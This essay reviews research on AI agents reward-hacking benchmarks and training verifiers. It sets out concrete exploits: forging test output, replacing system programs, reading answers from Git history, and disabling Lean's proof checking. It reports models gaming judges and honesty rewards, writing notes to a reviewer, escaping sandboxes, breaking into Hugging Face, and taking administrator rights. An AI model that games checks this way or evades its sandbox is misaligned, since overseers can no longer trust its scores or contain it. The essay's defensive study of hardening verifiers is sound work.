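A simple program can detect signs of some of the classes. Searching the grader's code for `eval(` takes seconds and finds the flaw in AgentBench. BenchJack's agent can also use a scanner that checks container build files for problems such as root access, and a program that traces where the grader reads data that the agent being tested might have written. Running these tools requires no judgement, and an environment builder could run them on every code change.

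Such rules do worse on logic flaws. Wang and colleagues say that static rules cover judge-prompt injection and evaluation logic gaps poorly, and they warn in their instructions for one version of BenchJack that "false negatives are certain". They give the example of FieldWorkArena, a benchmark of practical workplace tasks. Its validation function checks that the last message came from the assistant and then awards full marks, whatever the message contains. Most people who read those few lines would spot the problem, but a pattern search has nothing to match because the defect is a missing check.

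MLE-bench had a flaw that was harder for human reviewers to foresee. It kept the answers to its machine-learning competitions in a folder that the agent had no permission to read, so a reviewer who checked where the answers were could reasonably have concluded that they were secure. But the benchmark had made its test sets by splitting public data from the competition site Kaggle with a fixed random seed. An agent could recover the answers by downloading the original data and repeating the split, and BenchJack's exploit did this for 74 of the 75 competitions. Neither the fixed seed nor the internet access would look suspicious on its own, because researchers fix seeds so that others can reproduce their work, and agents often need the internet to install software. To foresee the exploit, a reviewer had to notice that the seed, the public data and the internet access together exposed the answers.

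Wang and colleagues told the attacking agent not to cheat by downloading files, so this exploit arguably shouldn't count. But they also describe one that needs no download. The benchmark ran a validation service that the agent could query without limit, and a file in the container revealed the score needed for a gold medal, so the agent could adjust its submission until it reached that score. A reviewer would have been more likely to find this exploit, because the service and the file were both in plain view.

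### The same exploits return, several to a task

BenchJack's agent could read the grader's code and was looking for one exploit that would work on as many tasks as possible. Zhong and colleagues tested conditions closer to training. They gave three frontier models the instructions for 1,968 terminal tasks from five collections, withheld the verifiers' code, and told the models to look for shortcuts. A judging model then separated exploits from legitimate solutions among the passing attempts. The researchers checked the first 49 environments with a reported exploit by hand and found no false alarms. They found that 323 tasks (16 percent) were hackable.

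Similar exploits turned up across different tasks and benchmarks. Agents read answers from unguarded files, or replaced a system program with a script that printed what the tests expected. This supports the view that most exploits were foreseeable, since a reviewer who has studied a dozen hacked tasks knows much of what to look for in the next one.

Many of the hackable tasks had several distinct exploits. In one task, the agent had to set up a virtual display that offered three screen resolutions. Some agents built empty software packages with the right names, so that the system listed the display driver as installed. Others started a dummy process whose command line looked like that of a real display server. Others replaced `xrandr`, the program that reports the available resolutions, with a script that printed the three resolutions the tests required. A task author who fixed only one of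 these exploits would have left the other two.

All three exploits work because the tests inspect a machine that the agent administers. A reviewer who had noted this weakness in advance would have covered the fake packages, the fake process and the fake program without thinking of any of them. Fixing the weakness is harder, because the agent's task is to install packages and start processes, and it can't do that without the access that makes the cheating possible.

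*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) sorts the 3,632 successful exploit attempts from this audit into eleven overlapping categories. The most common, at 62 percent, was the hollow implementation, which passes the tests but contains no real logic. Another 29 percent fabricated the expected output, 15 percent read the verifier's code or an answer key, and 12 percent replaced or altered programs or libraries. Only 6 percent manipulated a timer, counter or score. Bercovich and colleagues stress that these exploits were specific to each task and did not come from the shared evaluation harness, which makes them harder to fix.

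BenchJack typically found a flaw in shared code that made a whole benchmark exploitable, while *Terminal Wrench* typically found that the tests for one particular task were too weak to distinguish real work from a hollow imitation. Some of this difference must come from the audits' methods, since an attacker that reads the harness and looks for a universal exploit will tend to find one. A policy in training usually sees one task at a time and can't read the verifier, so the *Terminal Wrench* categories are probably the better guide for training environments.

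Weak tests are foreseeable as a class, and anyone who has written software tests knows about them. But finding them takes more work than finding a shared container, because the reviewer has to start again with every task. At a minute per question, a 30-item checklist takes half an hour, which is affordable given what a task usually costs. A minute is enough to see whether a container runs as root, but rarely enough to decide whether a program that does nothing useful could pass a given set of tests.

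### Fuzzing a verifier before training

A program can speed up that decision by generating the bad solutions. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) proposes fuzzing verifiers before training, which means feeding them many deliberately awkward inputs to see which they wrongly accept. Ray wrote verifiers for mathematical answers, tool calls (structured commands that a model sends to other software) and short programs. Each verifier had a buggy version and a stricter one, and the fuzzer flagged any response that the buggy version accepted and the stricter one rejected.

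A hurried programmer might easily write these bugs. One mathematics verifier took the first number anywhere in the response as the answer, so a response that mentioned the right number and then concluded with a wrong one would pass. A tool-call verifier checked that the required fields existed but not what they contained. A code verifier accepted programs that printed the expected text instead of returning the right value. On average, the buggy versions accepted 83 percent of wrong mathematical answers, 87 percent of wrong tool calls and 56 percent of wrong programs, while the strict versions accepted none.

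A single check often made a large difference. Requiring a marked final answer cut the mathematics verifier's false acceptances from 83 to 23 percent, and requiring tight numerical agreement removed the rest. For the tool-call verifier, checking the values of the arguments helped most, cutting false acceptances from 75 to 37 percent.

Ray also measured how quickly a simple search would find these bugs without access to the code. The search drew responses from a fixed pool of templates, and its only feedback was whether the verifier accepted them. It found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials for mathematics and 98 of 100 for tool calls, and within four attempts in every trial. If most real exploits were this common, the argument about one-in-10,000 events would hardly matter.

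However, Ray planted the bugs deliberately and wrote the templates that triggered them. The experiment shows that ordinary bugs are easy to find and repair once somebody suspects them, but not how many of the exploits in real training come from such bugs.

A smaller test on existing software is more informative about that. Ray ran some of the same cases through math-verify, an open-source checker for mathematical answers. It accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses, and all ten had the correct number in the text but not as a properly marked final answer. Many authors would accept the number wherever it appeared, so this may not be a bug. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could parse only 76 percent of all the responses, compared with 90 percent for math-verify.

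### How readers with a checklist did

Ray's fuzzer and BenchJack are both programs, so they provide little evidence about human readers. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They based their Agentic Benchmark Checklist on a study of 17 benchmarks, earlier reports of problems and their own experience building benchmarks. Its 43 items cover three areas. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. The remaining items cover how honestly a benchmark's builders report its weaknesses.

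Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten well-known benchmarks and then ran experiments to confirm each issue that it identified. Seven benchmarks had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Some of the problems were serious:

- SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, stored its tests in a password-protected archive on a disk that the agent could write to. The password didn't prevent anyone from listing or overwriting the archive's contents, so an agent could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100 percent.
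- τ-bench, which simulates customer service, includes airline requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. Because success means leaving the database unchanged, an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline tasks and beat an agent built on GPT-4o.
- KernelBench tested kernels on random numbers but never varied the shape or memory layout of the data. This inflated the share of correct kernels by about 31 percentage points.

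These results support the optimists. People inspected the benchmarks with a list of questions, found defects, and confirmed them by experiment. The defect in SWE-Lancer was enough for a perfect score.

Some discoveries came from trial runs rather than from reading. When Zhu and colleagues revised CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on web applications, they noticed in trial runs that agents always passed one type of attack. The cause was a server that the agent could reach directly, without attacking anything. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which applied the same checklist to agents that try to improve on published scientific results, likewise reports that a pilot study exposed the shortcuts that its protocol now closes.

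The checklist's scores also allow a rough test of what its readers missed, because BenchJack later attacked four of the same benchmarks. UIUC Kang Lab, the research group behind the checklist, published the scores below for those four, out of 100.

| Benchmark | Outcome validity | Task validity | Tasks that BenchJack exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 100 | 90 | 74 of 75 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 50 | 100 | 500 of 500 |
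| OSWorld | 66.7 | 80 | 369 of 369 |
| WebArena | 50 | 40 | 812 of 812 |

MLE-bench had the highest checklist score of the four benchmarks, 94.1 overall, yet BenchJack still exploited nearly all of it. The score weights every item equally, though, while an attacker needs only one flaw, and the one task-validity item that MLE-bench failed might have been the relevant one. The readers did give SWE-bench Verified a low mark for outcome validity, because its tests could pass incorrect patches.

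The full mark for SWE-bench Verified's task validity is more troubling. That part of the checklist includes an item on isolating agents completely from the correct answers. Zhu and colleagues published in July 2025, and in September a user reported that agents were finding answers in the repositories' version history. Unless the readers had decided that the item didn't apply, they considered the right question and answered it wrongly. They needed to recognize that version history could contain answers, and no improvement to the list of classes would have prevented their mistake.

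### How much a taxonomy can prove

Wang and colleagues checked that their eight classes covered every incident they had reviewed. The check was bound to succeed, because they had drawn up the classes to fit those incidents and would have widened a class or added a ninth for any incident that didn't fit. A more informative test is how well the classes fit cases that came later.

A little evidence suggests that the taxonomy is reasonably stable, at least over one month and when used by the people who invented it. Zhong and colleagues describe an earlier version of the work, published in April 2026, which had seven attack patterns. Buntz (2026) reported in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the Berkeley group had attacked eight benchmarks by then. At least five of the ten benchmarks in the May audit were new, yet the list grew by only one class. Judging by a summary of the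 April version on the news aggregator daily.dev, the added class was excessive permissions, which Wang and colleagues say rarely breaks a benchmark by itself.

But a taxonomy can also be stable because its classes are vague. The class of evaluation logic gaps includes cases where an agent gets full marks by satisfying an easier property without performing the task, which is close to the definition of an exploit. One KernelBench exploit collected by Zhong and colleagues applies to tasks that compute an average error over a large batch of random numbers. The average hardly varies between batches, so a submission can skip the computation and return a constant. The grader compares the output with the correct value, as it should, and the two agree within the permitted tolerance. One could call this a logic gap, but knowing only the name of the class would not have helped a reviewer think of it.

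Even the people who devised the classes don't apply them consistently. They use the `conftest.py` exploit as an example of an isolation failure. In their audit summary, they list it under trusting untrusted output, and in their detailed account, they list it under both that class and evaluation logic gaps. If the same nine lines of code can fit three classes, showing that an exploit fits one of them doesn't mean much.

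Another problem with the figure of 219 flaws in eight classes is that the audit could not have found that the classes were incomplete. Wang and colleagues instructed BenchJack's agent to check for each of the eight classes and to label every finding with one of them, with no label for anything else. A flaw of a ninth kind would have gone unreported or been given the nearest label. They acknowledge that the taxonomy may not be exhaustive for new kinds of evaluation.

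The exploits don't have this weakness, because a benchmark's score doesn't depend on how the flaw is classified. BenchJack's near-perfect scores show that flaws of these familiar kinds were enough to defeat nine popular benchmarks, but leave open what share of the exploits found in training would fall outside the classes, and whether a person would have found what a coding agent found. Wang and colleagues add that they haven't shown models using these exploits in normal evaluations, and that some might be hard for a model to construct.

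Optimists have a good reply to the complaint about vague classes. A reviewer can get an environment fixed by identifying the class of exploit and where it could occur, without predicting the exact exploit. The label hardly matters, because an environment's author who learns that the patch and the tests share a container knows what to change, whether she calls the problem an isolation failure or a logic gap.

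Naming the flaw's location in the code also makes a reviewer's claim specific enough to be proved wrong. "This benchmark has a logic gap" is probably true of almost any benchmark. The benchmark's author can check a更 specific claim in a few minutes, such as "This line turns a scoring error into an empty score, and the code that awards medals doesn't treat an empty score as a failure." Wang and colleagues required BenchJack's agent to give a file and a line number for its findings, and a human reviewer could do the same.

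The reply works well for flaws in shared code, but less well for the hollow implementations that dominate *Terminal Wrench*. For these, the reviewer can only point to the task's whole test suite and claim that some worthless program could pass it, which is true in principle of almost any finite set of tests. A reviewer who wrote this about all 1,968 tasks would have predicted every hollow implementation in the audit, but she would also have flagged the 84 percent of tasks that three frontier models failed to hack. To say something useful about a particular task, she would have to describe a worthless program that passes its tests, which is the exploit itself.

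## The case for removing openings instead of predicting exploits

A reviewer who can't think of a worthless program that passes the tests can still protect the system that runs them. She can list what the verifier relies on, such as its code, the answers, the clock, the Python interpreter and the file that holds the score, and check whether the policy can read the answers or change anything on the list. Any such access is an opening, and she can remove it without predicting an exploit.

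Removing openings is attractive because nobody can list everything a policy must not do, but a task's author can usually list the few things it is supposed to hand over. A designer can then block everything else.

### What each measure closes

The main measure is to run the verifier where the policy can't reach it, usually in a fresh container that starts after the policy has finished and receives only the files the task asked for. If the policy replaced the shell or the test runner in its own container, the verifier doesn't use the replacement. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that converts tasks to this setup automatically. The program runs the reference solution in a disposable container, records which files it changed, and uses the record to choose which paths to copy into the clean container for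 grading. A model then attempts the converted task to check that it is still solvable.

They measured the effect on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, with Claude Opus 5 as the attacker. In one condition, the attacker received descriptions of eight published exploits, all of which tamper with a program or script that the verifier later runs. Separation alone cut the attacker's success rate from 95 to 18 percent of attempts. Without the descriptions, the rate fell from 70 to 30 percent. When the attacker could read the verifier's source, the rate fell only from 99 to 96 percent.

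Zeng and colleagues also ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair on these tasks, with and without separation. The success rate of the published exploits ended at 5 percent with separation and 82 percent without it. Repeated patching in a shared container therefore did far less against these exploits than separation alone did. Still, 30 percent is a high rate for an attacker with no inside knowledge.

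Separation does little good if the policy can read the answers, so designers also have to withhold them. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, supplies no repository history beyond the starting state and copies its grading rubric into the container only after the agent's turn ends. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) reports similar measures in training environments, where the developers clean version histories and remove files that could reveal solutions. They also write blocking rules based on hacks they have already observed. Writing such rules is a form of prediction, so developers evidently combine removing openings with predicting exploits.

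Restricting permissions and network access limits what a policy can alter or fetch. Parsing the policy's answer as structured data prevents the verifier from running it as code. AgentBench called `eval()` on answers until a patch replaced it with a parser that accepts only plain values such as numbers, strings and lists. Running the verifier in a separate container doesn't remove the need for safe parsing. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) found verifiers that load submissions in formats such as Python's pickle, which can execute code while loading, so a submission can act inside the verifier's own container.

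The remaining measure is to confirm that an honest solution exists and passes. This removes impossible tasks, on which only exploits can earn reward, and reveals boundaries that are too tight.

Zheng and colleagues labelled 456 attempts from public runs on three benchmarks and found 419 exploit episodes. To estimate how much several of these measures contribute, they worked out which episodes each measure would have made impossible on its own. The table separates leaks, where the agent sees protected information, from tampering, where it alters something that belongs to the verifier.

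| Measure, used alone | Share of exposed tasks where it closes the route |
|---|---|
| Separate environment for the verifier | 82 to 95% for leaks, tampering, undeclared inputs and forged scores |
| Agent runs without administrator rights | About half for leaks and for tampering |
| Read-only task files | A third for tampering |
| Hidden verifier files | Most of what a separate verifier achieves for leaks |
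| Restricted system calls and privileges | 2% |
| Blocked network | 2% |

These figures describe routes that agents took, and an agent may look for another route if one is closed. The figure for the network is low because most of the exploits collected were local, and it would be much higher on a benchmark with public answers. Even so, a reviewer with limited time can reasonably use the table to decide which openings to remove first.

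### Patches that left the boundary where it was

Wang and colleagues tested patching benchmarks without redesigning them. For each of the ten benchmarks, a coding agent wrote patches using BenchJack's exploit and list of flaws. The patches blocked almost all of the original exploits. BenchJack then attacked the patched benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks exploited before | Tasks exploited after one round of patches |
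|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 | 17 of 17 |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 | 74 of 75 |
| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 | 79 of 88 |
| Terminal-Bench | 241 of 241 | 228 of 241 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 500 | 400 of 500 |
| NetArena | 5,000 of 5,030 | 3,487 of 5,030 |
| AgentBench | 300 of 903 | 135 of 903 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 of 731 | 171 of 731 |
| OSWorld | 369 of 369 | 29 of 369 |
| WebArena | 812 of 812 | 52 of 812 |

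All three patches failed because the agent had administrator rights in the container where the verifier ran, so it could change whatever the patch relied on. Terminal-Bench's patch put random markers around the test output so that text printed elsewhere could no longer pass as a result. BenchJack replaced the shell that ran the tests, and its forged results appeared between the markers. FrontierSWE's patch searched for a trustworthy copy of Python and accepted one that the attacker had planted. SkillsBench's patch deleted suspiciously small programs from certain folders, so the attacker padded its programs with comments until they were large enough to escape deletion.

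Wang and colleagues call flaws of this kind "design choices to be undone" rather than bugs. A bug is code that doesn't do what its designer meant, and a programmer can correct it in place. Terminal-Bench ran its tests in the agent's container, as its designers intended, so the remedy is to run them somewhere else, which changes how the benchmark is built. Across the ten benchmarks, the best predictor of whether patches held was whether the grader's data came from a different user account, process or container than the agent's.

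The patched version of SWE-bench Pro partly separates the submission from its grading. It gives the submission a read-only workspace, writes results to a separate location, blocks network access, and interprets the logs outside the container. BenchJack exploited 23 percent of its tasks, compared with 80 percent for SWE-bench Verified. The exploited tasks in SWE-bench Pro were all in Python, where BenchJack succeeded on 171 of 266. It exploited none of the 465 tasks in other programming languages. For many of the Python tasks, pytest still loaded files from the submitted patch, so the submission could forge the results as the tests ran.

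MLE-bench fits the pattern less well. Its patch removed the private answers from the agent's container, moved grading outside it, and replaced the fixed random seed that had let an attacker reconstruct the test set. But the test rows kept their original Kaggle identifiers, and the patch left the network open so that agents could reach the language models that drive them. The attacker downloaded the public data and used the identifiers to look up the answers. In *sudo L7*, the network allows connections only to those models, and the same rule would have blocked the attacker's download in MLE-bench.

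The predictor was also proposed after the results were known, and it is based on only ten cases. Wang and colleagues classify OSWorld as both separated and not separated, because its grader runs on a separate machine but reads files and settings from the one the agent controls. Separation is evidently a matter of degree, and a reviewer has to trace each piece of evidence back to whoever could have written it.

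Repeated patching worked well on benchmarks with sounder designs. Wang and colleagues put AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro through three rounds of patching, with a new attack after each. The share of hackable tasks fell below 10 percent on all four, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena. They had chosen these four because the first patches had held up best there, so the result is weak evidence about benchmarks in general, and a zero means only that BenchJack found nothing more. But the result suggests that finding and fixing individual exploits becomes productive once the boundary is in roughly the right place.

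### Testing the wall as well as drawing it

A test environment may lack a boundary that its design includes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed incidents in which Claude models reached real computer systems during security tests because an outside evaluator's environment had an internet connection that should have been closed. Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and asked its evaluation partners to adopt several layers.

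Before a run, partners should have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration. The model should then try to escape under close human supervision, with no internet access and preferably inside a second sandbox. Partners should also confirm that every task is solvable in principle, because agents often look for other ways to finish when they find that their target doesn't work.

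The checks cover different failures. Reading the settings finds ones that are wrong, while a supervised test can reveal a sandbox that doesn't behave as its settings imply. The solvability check requires no knowledge of the sandbox. Anthropic offers this advice as a lesson from the incidents, not an experimental result, so how much each check adds is unknown. The advice implies that a reviewer who removes openings still needs an attacker, at least to test whether the openings are gone.

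Isolation software can itself have flaws, as OpenAI found in July 2026 when its models escaped a sealed sandbox through an unknown vulnerability. Zheng and colleagues describe a smaller case on SkillsBench, where an agent went through the sandbox's control program. That program isn't in any of the task's files, so a reviewer could have read the whole task without seeing it.

### Where separation doesn't help

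Some tasks leave nothing for a verifier to check. Zhong and colleagues mention a Terminal-Bench task that asks the agent to shred a file, which means overwriting its contents several times before deleting it. From inside the container, a shredded file looks the same as one that was merely deleted, because both are gone. Changing the tests can't solve this, because the verifier would need access to the underlying disk. A developer has to either use different infrastructure for such a task or drop it.

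Other tasks are hard to separate because their result is the state of a machine, not a file. For example, the virtual display with three resolutions has to run on the computer that the agent set up. From 241 hackable terminal tasks in one collection, Zeng and colleagues kept the 155 whose reference solution still passed after separation and that their solver could complete. The other 86 failed at least one of these conditions, so separation broke at most 36% of the tasks.

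GPU kernels pose a similar problem, because a verifier has to run the submitted code in order to time it. Zeng and colleagues therefore used separate containers and moved the timing into an external profiler. On 53 KernelBench tasks, these changes reduced the success rate of another attacking model, GPT-5.6-Sol, from 86 percent of attempts to zero when it couldn't read the verifier. It still succeeded in 97 percent of attempts when it could. On one task, the attacker wrote a kernel that gave correct results while the verifier checked them but returned zeros, which take less time to compute, while the verifier timed it. The attacker couldn't tamper with the clock, and the measured time was accurate, but the verifier didn't check the outputs of the timed runs.

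Isolation has no effect on faults in what the verifier requires. Zheng and colleagues estimated that none of the six measures closed any route that depended on an inadequate test or on a verifier that recorded a crash as a pass. Isolation also does not stop most of the hollow implementations in *Terminal Wrench*, because they are submitted as the files that the tasks required.

An exploit can also cross the boundary inside the submission itself. Zheng and colleagues give an example from Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The verifier ran in isolation and rebuilt the project from scratch. The agent's proof file contained a setting that switched off Lean's proof checking, followed by an invalid proof, and it earned full reward. A rule against that setting would stop this exploit, but a designer thinking about the boundary would exclude every setting that lets a submission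 configure its own checker.

A judging model is harder to protect because it has to read what the policy wrote, even if markers can help it distinguish that text from its instructions. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies during training, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had carried this behavior over from environments whose prompts did mention one. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

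Every restriction can also exclude honest work, and hardened verifiers tend to reject more of it. Zeng and colleagues describe a task that asks for a command-line image classifier. To stop one exploit, their repairing model narrowed the list of files passed to the verifier. All 11 known solutions still passed, but when a model solved the task afresh, its honest solution failed because its launcher depended on a second file, `cli_tool.py`, that was not on the list. The repairing model added the file and kept the new checks, after which all 12 solutions passed. Getting the list right the first time would have required foreseeing an honest solution that nobody had written yet, rather than an exploit.

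## Known exploits one by one: could a reviewer have named them?

A reviewer who has studied past exploits should be able to name many of the next ones if training mostly repeats familiar exploits, but past cases will help her less if it mostly finds new ones. Eight documented incidents, two of them from before large language models, allow a rough test.

For each exploit, the main question is where someone could have seen the flaw before the run. Some flaws are visible in the environment's instructions, settings or scoring code. Others are visible only to someone who also knows the surrounding systems, such as the version-control software or the service that runs the model. Still others aren't written down anywhere, because they depend on how a physical device or a trained model happens to respond.

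### A racing boat and an accidental radio

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and nothing directly for progress around the course, although most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20 percent more than human players, and more than it could have earned by completing the course in the normal way.

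OpenAI's researchers included the game in an internal benchmark because they assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. A reviewer could have checked this assumption before any training by asking whether a boat can keep collecting points without finishing.

There was even a formal test. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, which pays an agent for steps on the way to a goal, and notes that such rewards can change the best policy unless they are "potential-based". Ng, Harada and Russell had proved in 1999 that potential-based rewards are safe in this respect. Leaving aside the discounting of later rewards, they have the form

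bonus = Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

where Φ is any measure of how good a position is. If Φ is the distance covered along the course, a boat that circles back to its starting point loses exactly what it gained, so a lap earns nothing. In CoastRunners, every lap of the lagoon earned three more targets. The test reveals the flaw, though not whether circling pays better than racing, which depends on where the targets are and how fast they return.

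Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), describe a flaw that was much harder to see. Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which scores many candidate designs, keeps the best and varies them. He wanted a circuit of ten transistors that would oscillate at 25 kilohertz without capacitors. The algorithm set up each candidate on real hardware and measured its output, with this score:

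```
if f > 60 Hz:  fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)
otherwise:     fitness = a
```

Here, a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings, and k is a constant. Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so early trials that rewarded only oscillation gave the algorithm nothing to build on. Layzell therefore included a, which rewards a strong output even if it is only noise.

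Half of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They used the tracks of the circuit board as an aerial, picking up radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory and amplifying them. The signals were steady enough over the two milliseconds of measurement to earn a good score.

Anyone who read the formula could have predicted that amplified noise would score. But the radio signals appeared in no formula or circuit diagram, and a reviewer would have had to consider everything in the room to foresee them. Some of Layzell's other circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, and some stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

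Layzell set the threshold at 60 hertz so that the 50-hertz hum of British mains electricity wouldn't count as oscillation. He had foreseen that a circuit might pick up an outside signal, and he had blocked the one source he thought of.

### Solutions left in a repository's history

SWE-bench gives an agent a software project as it stood just before a human developer fixed a bug. The benchmark's setup script copied the whole repository, including every later version, and then tried to go back in time:

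```
git clone -o origin <project> /testbed
git reset --hard <last version before the fix>
git remote remove origin
```

The second command restores the old files but doesn't delete the newer versions from the disk. The third removes the link to the online copy. Tags that mark later releases can remain after both commands, so an agent could still open a version that contained the fix. The benchmark's maintainers believed their script hid the later history.

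A reader who knew what these commands leave behind in Git, the version-control system, could have seen this flaw. In July 2025, an engineer at Epoch AI did. In an aside in a post about shrinking SWE-bench's container images, he asked whether they should include the history at all. He warned that a model might reach the fix through tags, or through saved versions that no branch points to any more. He thought this "unlikely to be a problem currently" but possible with future models. In September, a user reported that agents were doing it.

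The exploit kept appearing after it became public knowledge. Epoch AI now deletes all history after the date of each bug report and blocks network access, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, its page on how it runs the benchmark. Other evaluators still left similar openings. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an article from the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain reports an audit of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. In 63 percent of its successful solutions, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Its score dropped sharply once Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access.

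Rogero's survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), adds that when the developers of the Qwen coding models blocked certain GitHub actions, agents tried to get around the block with other commands. A reviewer in 2026 who knew the 2025 case could have named the exploit, but a list of forbidden commands would not have stopped it.

### Rewards that come from a model

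A reviewer can at least read code carefully and expect it to behave the same way each time. When a language model decides the reward, part of the verifier consists of billions of parameters, and nobody can tell how the model will behave by reading them.

In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark of everyday tasks on a simulated smartphone and use its verifier to train an agent. The verifier compares each action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a list of correct actions. It requires exact matches for items such as an email's identifier and uses a judging model to assess free text. In search tasks, the only action it checks is the message giving the user the answer, so the reward depends heavily on how the judging model assesses that message.

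During training, the agent learned to fill this message with increasingly complicated fragments of code, which overwhelmed the judge. In one published example, the task was to find the contact the user had the most calendar events with. The agent's message was a long series of nested conditions that named nobody, and the judge accepted it. Adding the same check on message style to every task stopped the exploit.

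A reviewer could have identified the judge as the weak point of the search tasks, but she could hardly have predicted that this kind of text would defeat it, because that depended on the judging model's weights. The closest familiar type of flaw is prompt injection. But the published message contains no instructions to the judge, so separating the agent's words from the judge's instructions probably wouldn't have helped.

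Ordinary accuracy tests wouldn't have revealed the problem either. Froger and colleagues compared the verifier's verdicts with human labels on 450 trajectories and found that 99 percent of the trajectories it accepted were correct. All 450 came from running various models on the benchmark's tasks. Training produces a different sample because it makes whatever attempts the verifier accepts more frequent.

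OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a milder case. OpenAI had trained its models for an optional "Nerdy" personality, using a reward meant to encourage that style. The models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After GPT-5.1 came out, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as ChatGPT produced without it.

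OpenAI found the cause by comparing outputs for the same problem with and without the creature words. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with those words higher.

The personality's prompt calls for playful language and enjoyment of the world's strangeness, but doesn't mention goblins. A reviewer might have guessed that such a reward would encourage some verbal habit, but she couldn't have known which one without an experiment. She could have scored many answers before training and listed the words that went with high scores. It's debatable whether the goblins were an exploit at all, since a goblin metaphor is arguably the playfulness that the reward was for, and one in an answer does no harm.

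The spread of goblin mentions is more worrying for anyone who reviews environments one at a time. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion when the prompt was absent. Model-written text then became training data for later models. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned the creatures even more often than its predecessor.

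Claude Mythos Preview's notes to "the reviewer" spread in a similar way. A person reading an environment whose prompt mentioned a reviewer could have predicted that the model would start writing to that reviewer. But the notes also appeared in tasks whose prompts mentioned no reviewer, and nothing in those tasks would have led anyone to expect them.

The excessive disclaimers, which earned a reward for honesty, were much easier to foresee. A reviewer who asked how a model could look honest without being more honest would probably have thought of disclaimers within a few minutes.

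Anthropic noticed both habits during the run, so it could return to a checkpoint from before the model had learned them, losing three days of training. OpenAI first saw the goblins clearly after it had released a model. Neither company describes having predicted its problem, and the consequences differed because one company noticed earlier than the other.

### A sandbox that was only partly offline

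Prime Intellect's *Uncovering a universal offline sandbox escape* (August 2026) shows that agents can sometimes look up answers even when their environment can connect only to the service that runs the model. This restriction, which *sudo L7*'s environment also has, seems to prevent lookups, and Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to adopt it by default for cybersecurity tests.

Prime Intellect, which develops tools for training and evaluating models, wanted to test monitors that watch an agent as it works. It started with a task it thought no model could complete, and planned to add tools one at a time. The agent had to recover a code word from a software repository, but the researchers had removed the file containing the word, deleted the later Git history and turned off web access. One run of GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, still submitted the right word.

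The agent still needed a connection to the service that ran the model, and that service could fetch web pages on request. The agent used this feature to find the public copy of the repository. It read only public pages. Prime Intellect and the makers of another evaluation framework have since restricted what the service may fetch for an agent.

A reviewer would have learned from the task's files that web access was off. To name the exploit, she also had to know what the model service could do, though this was an ordinary feature, not a hidden fault. After this case, reviewers can also ask, for any connection a sandbox permits, what the machine at the other end can reach.

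This experiment involved no training, and a single success is little evidence of how often other agents would find the route. Prime Intellect's researchers had guarded against the exploit they knew, which was finding the answer in the Git history, but they missed another way to find an existing answer.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox during cybersecurity tests and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to the tests. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by three outside researchers who worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, describes agents that coordinated over several days on an unsanctioned message board. OpenAI's technical report on the incident has enough detail to separate the parts a reviewer could have foreseen from the part she could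 not.

This began partly in training, with tasks that were impossible by accident. On May 8, an agent received a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. On May 12, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. Both agents looked for a workaround. A reviewer who compared the first task's instruction with its network settings would have seen that the task was impossible. Running a reference solution under the same settings, as Amazon does before training, should have caught both problems.

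A third training task had such a flaw. The agent had to create a post on a simulated social media site and give it a particular update time, but the site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent obtained administrator rights on its machine, changed the time and received a positive reward. Here too, a reviewer could have noticed the missing function.

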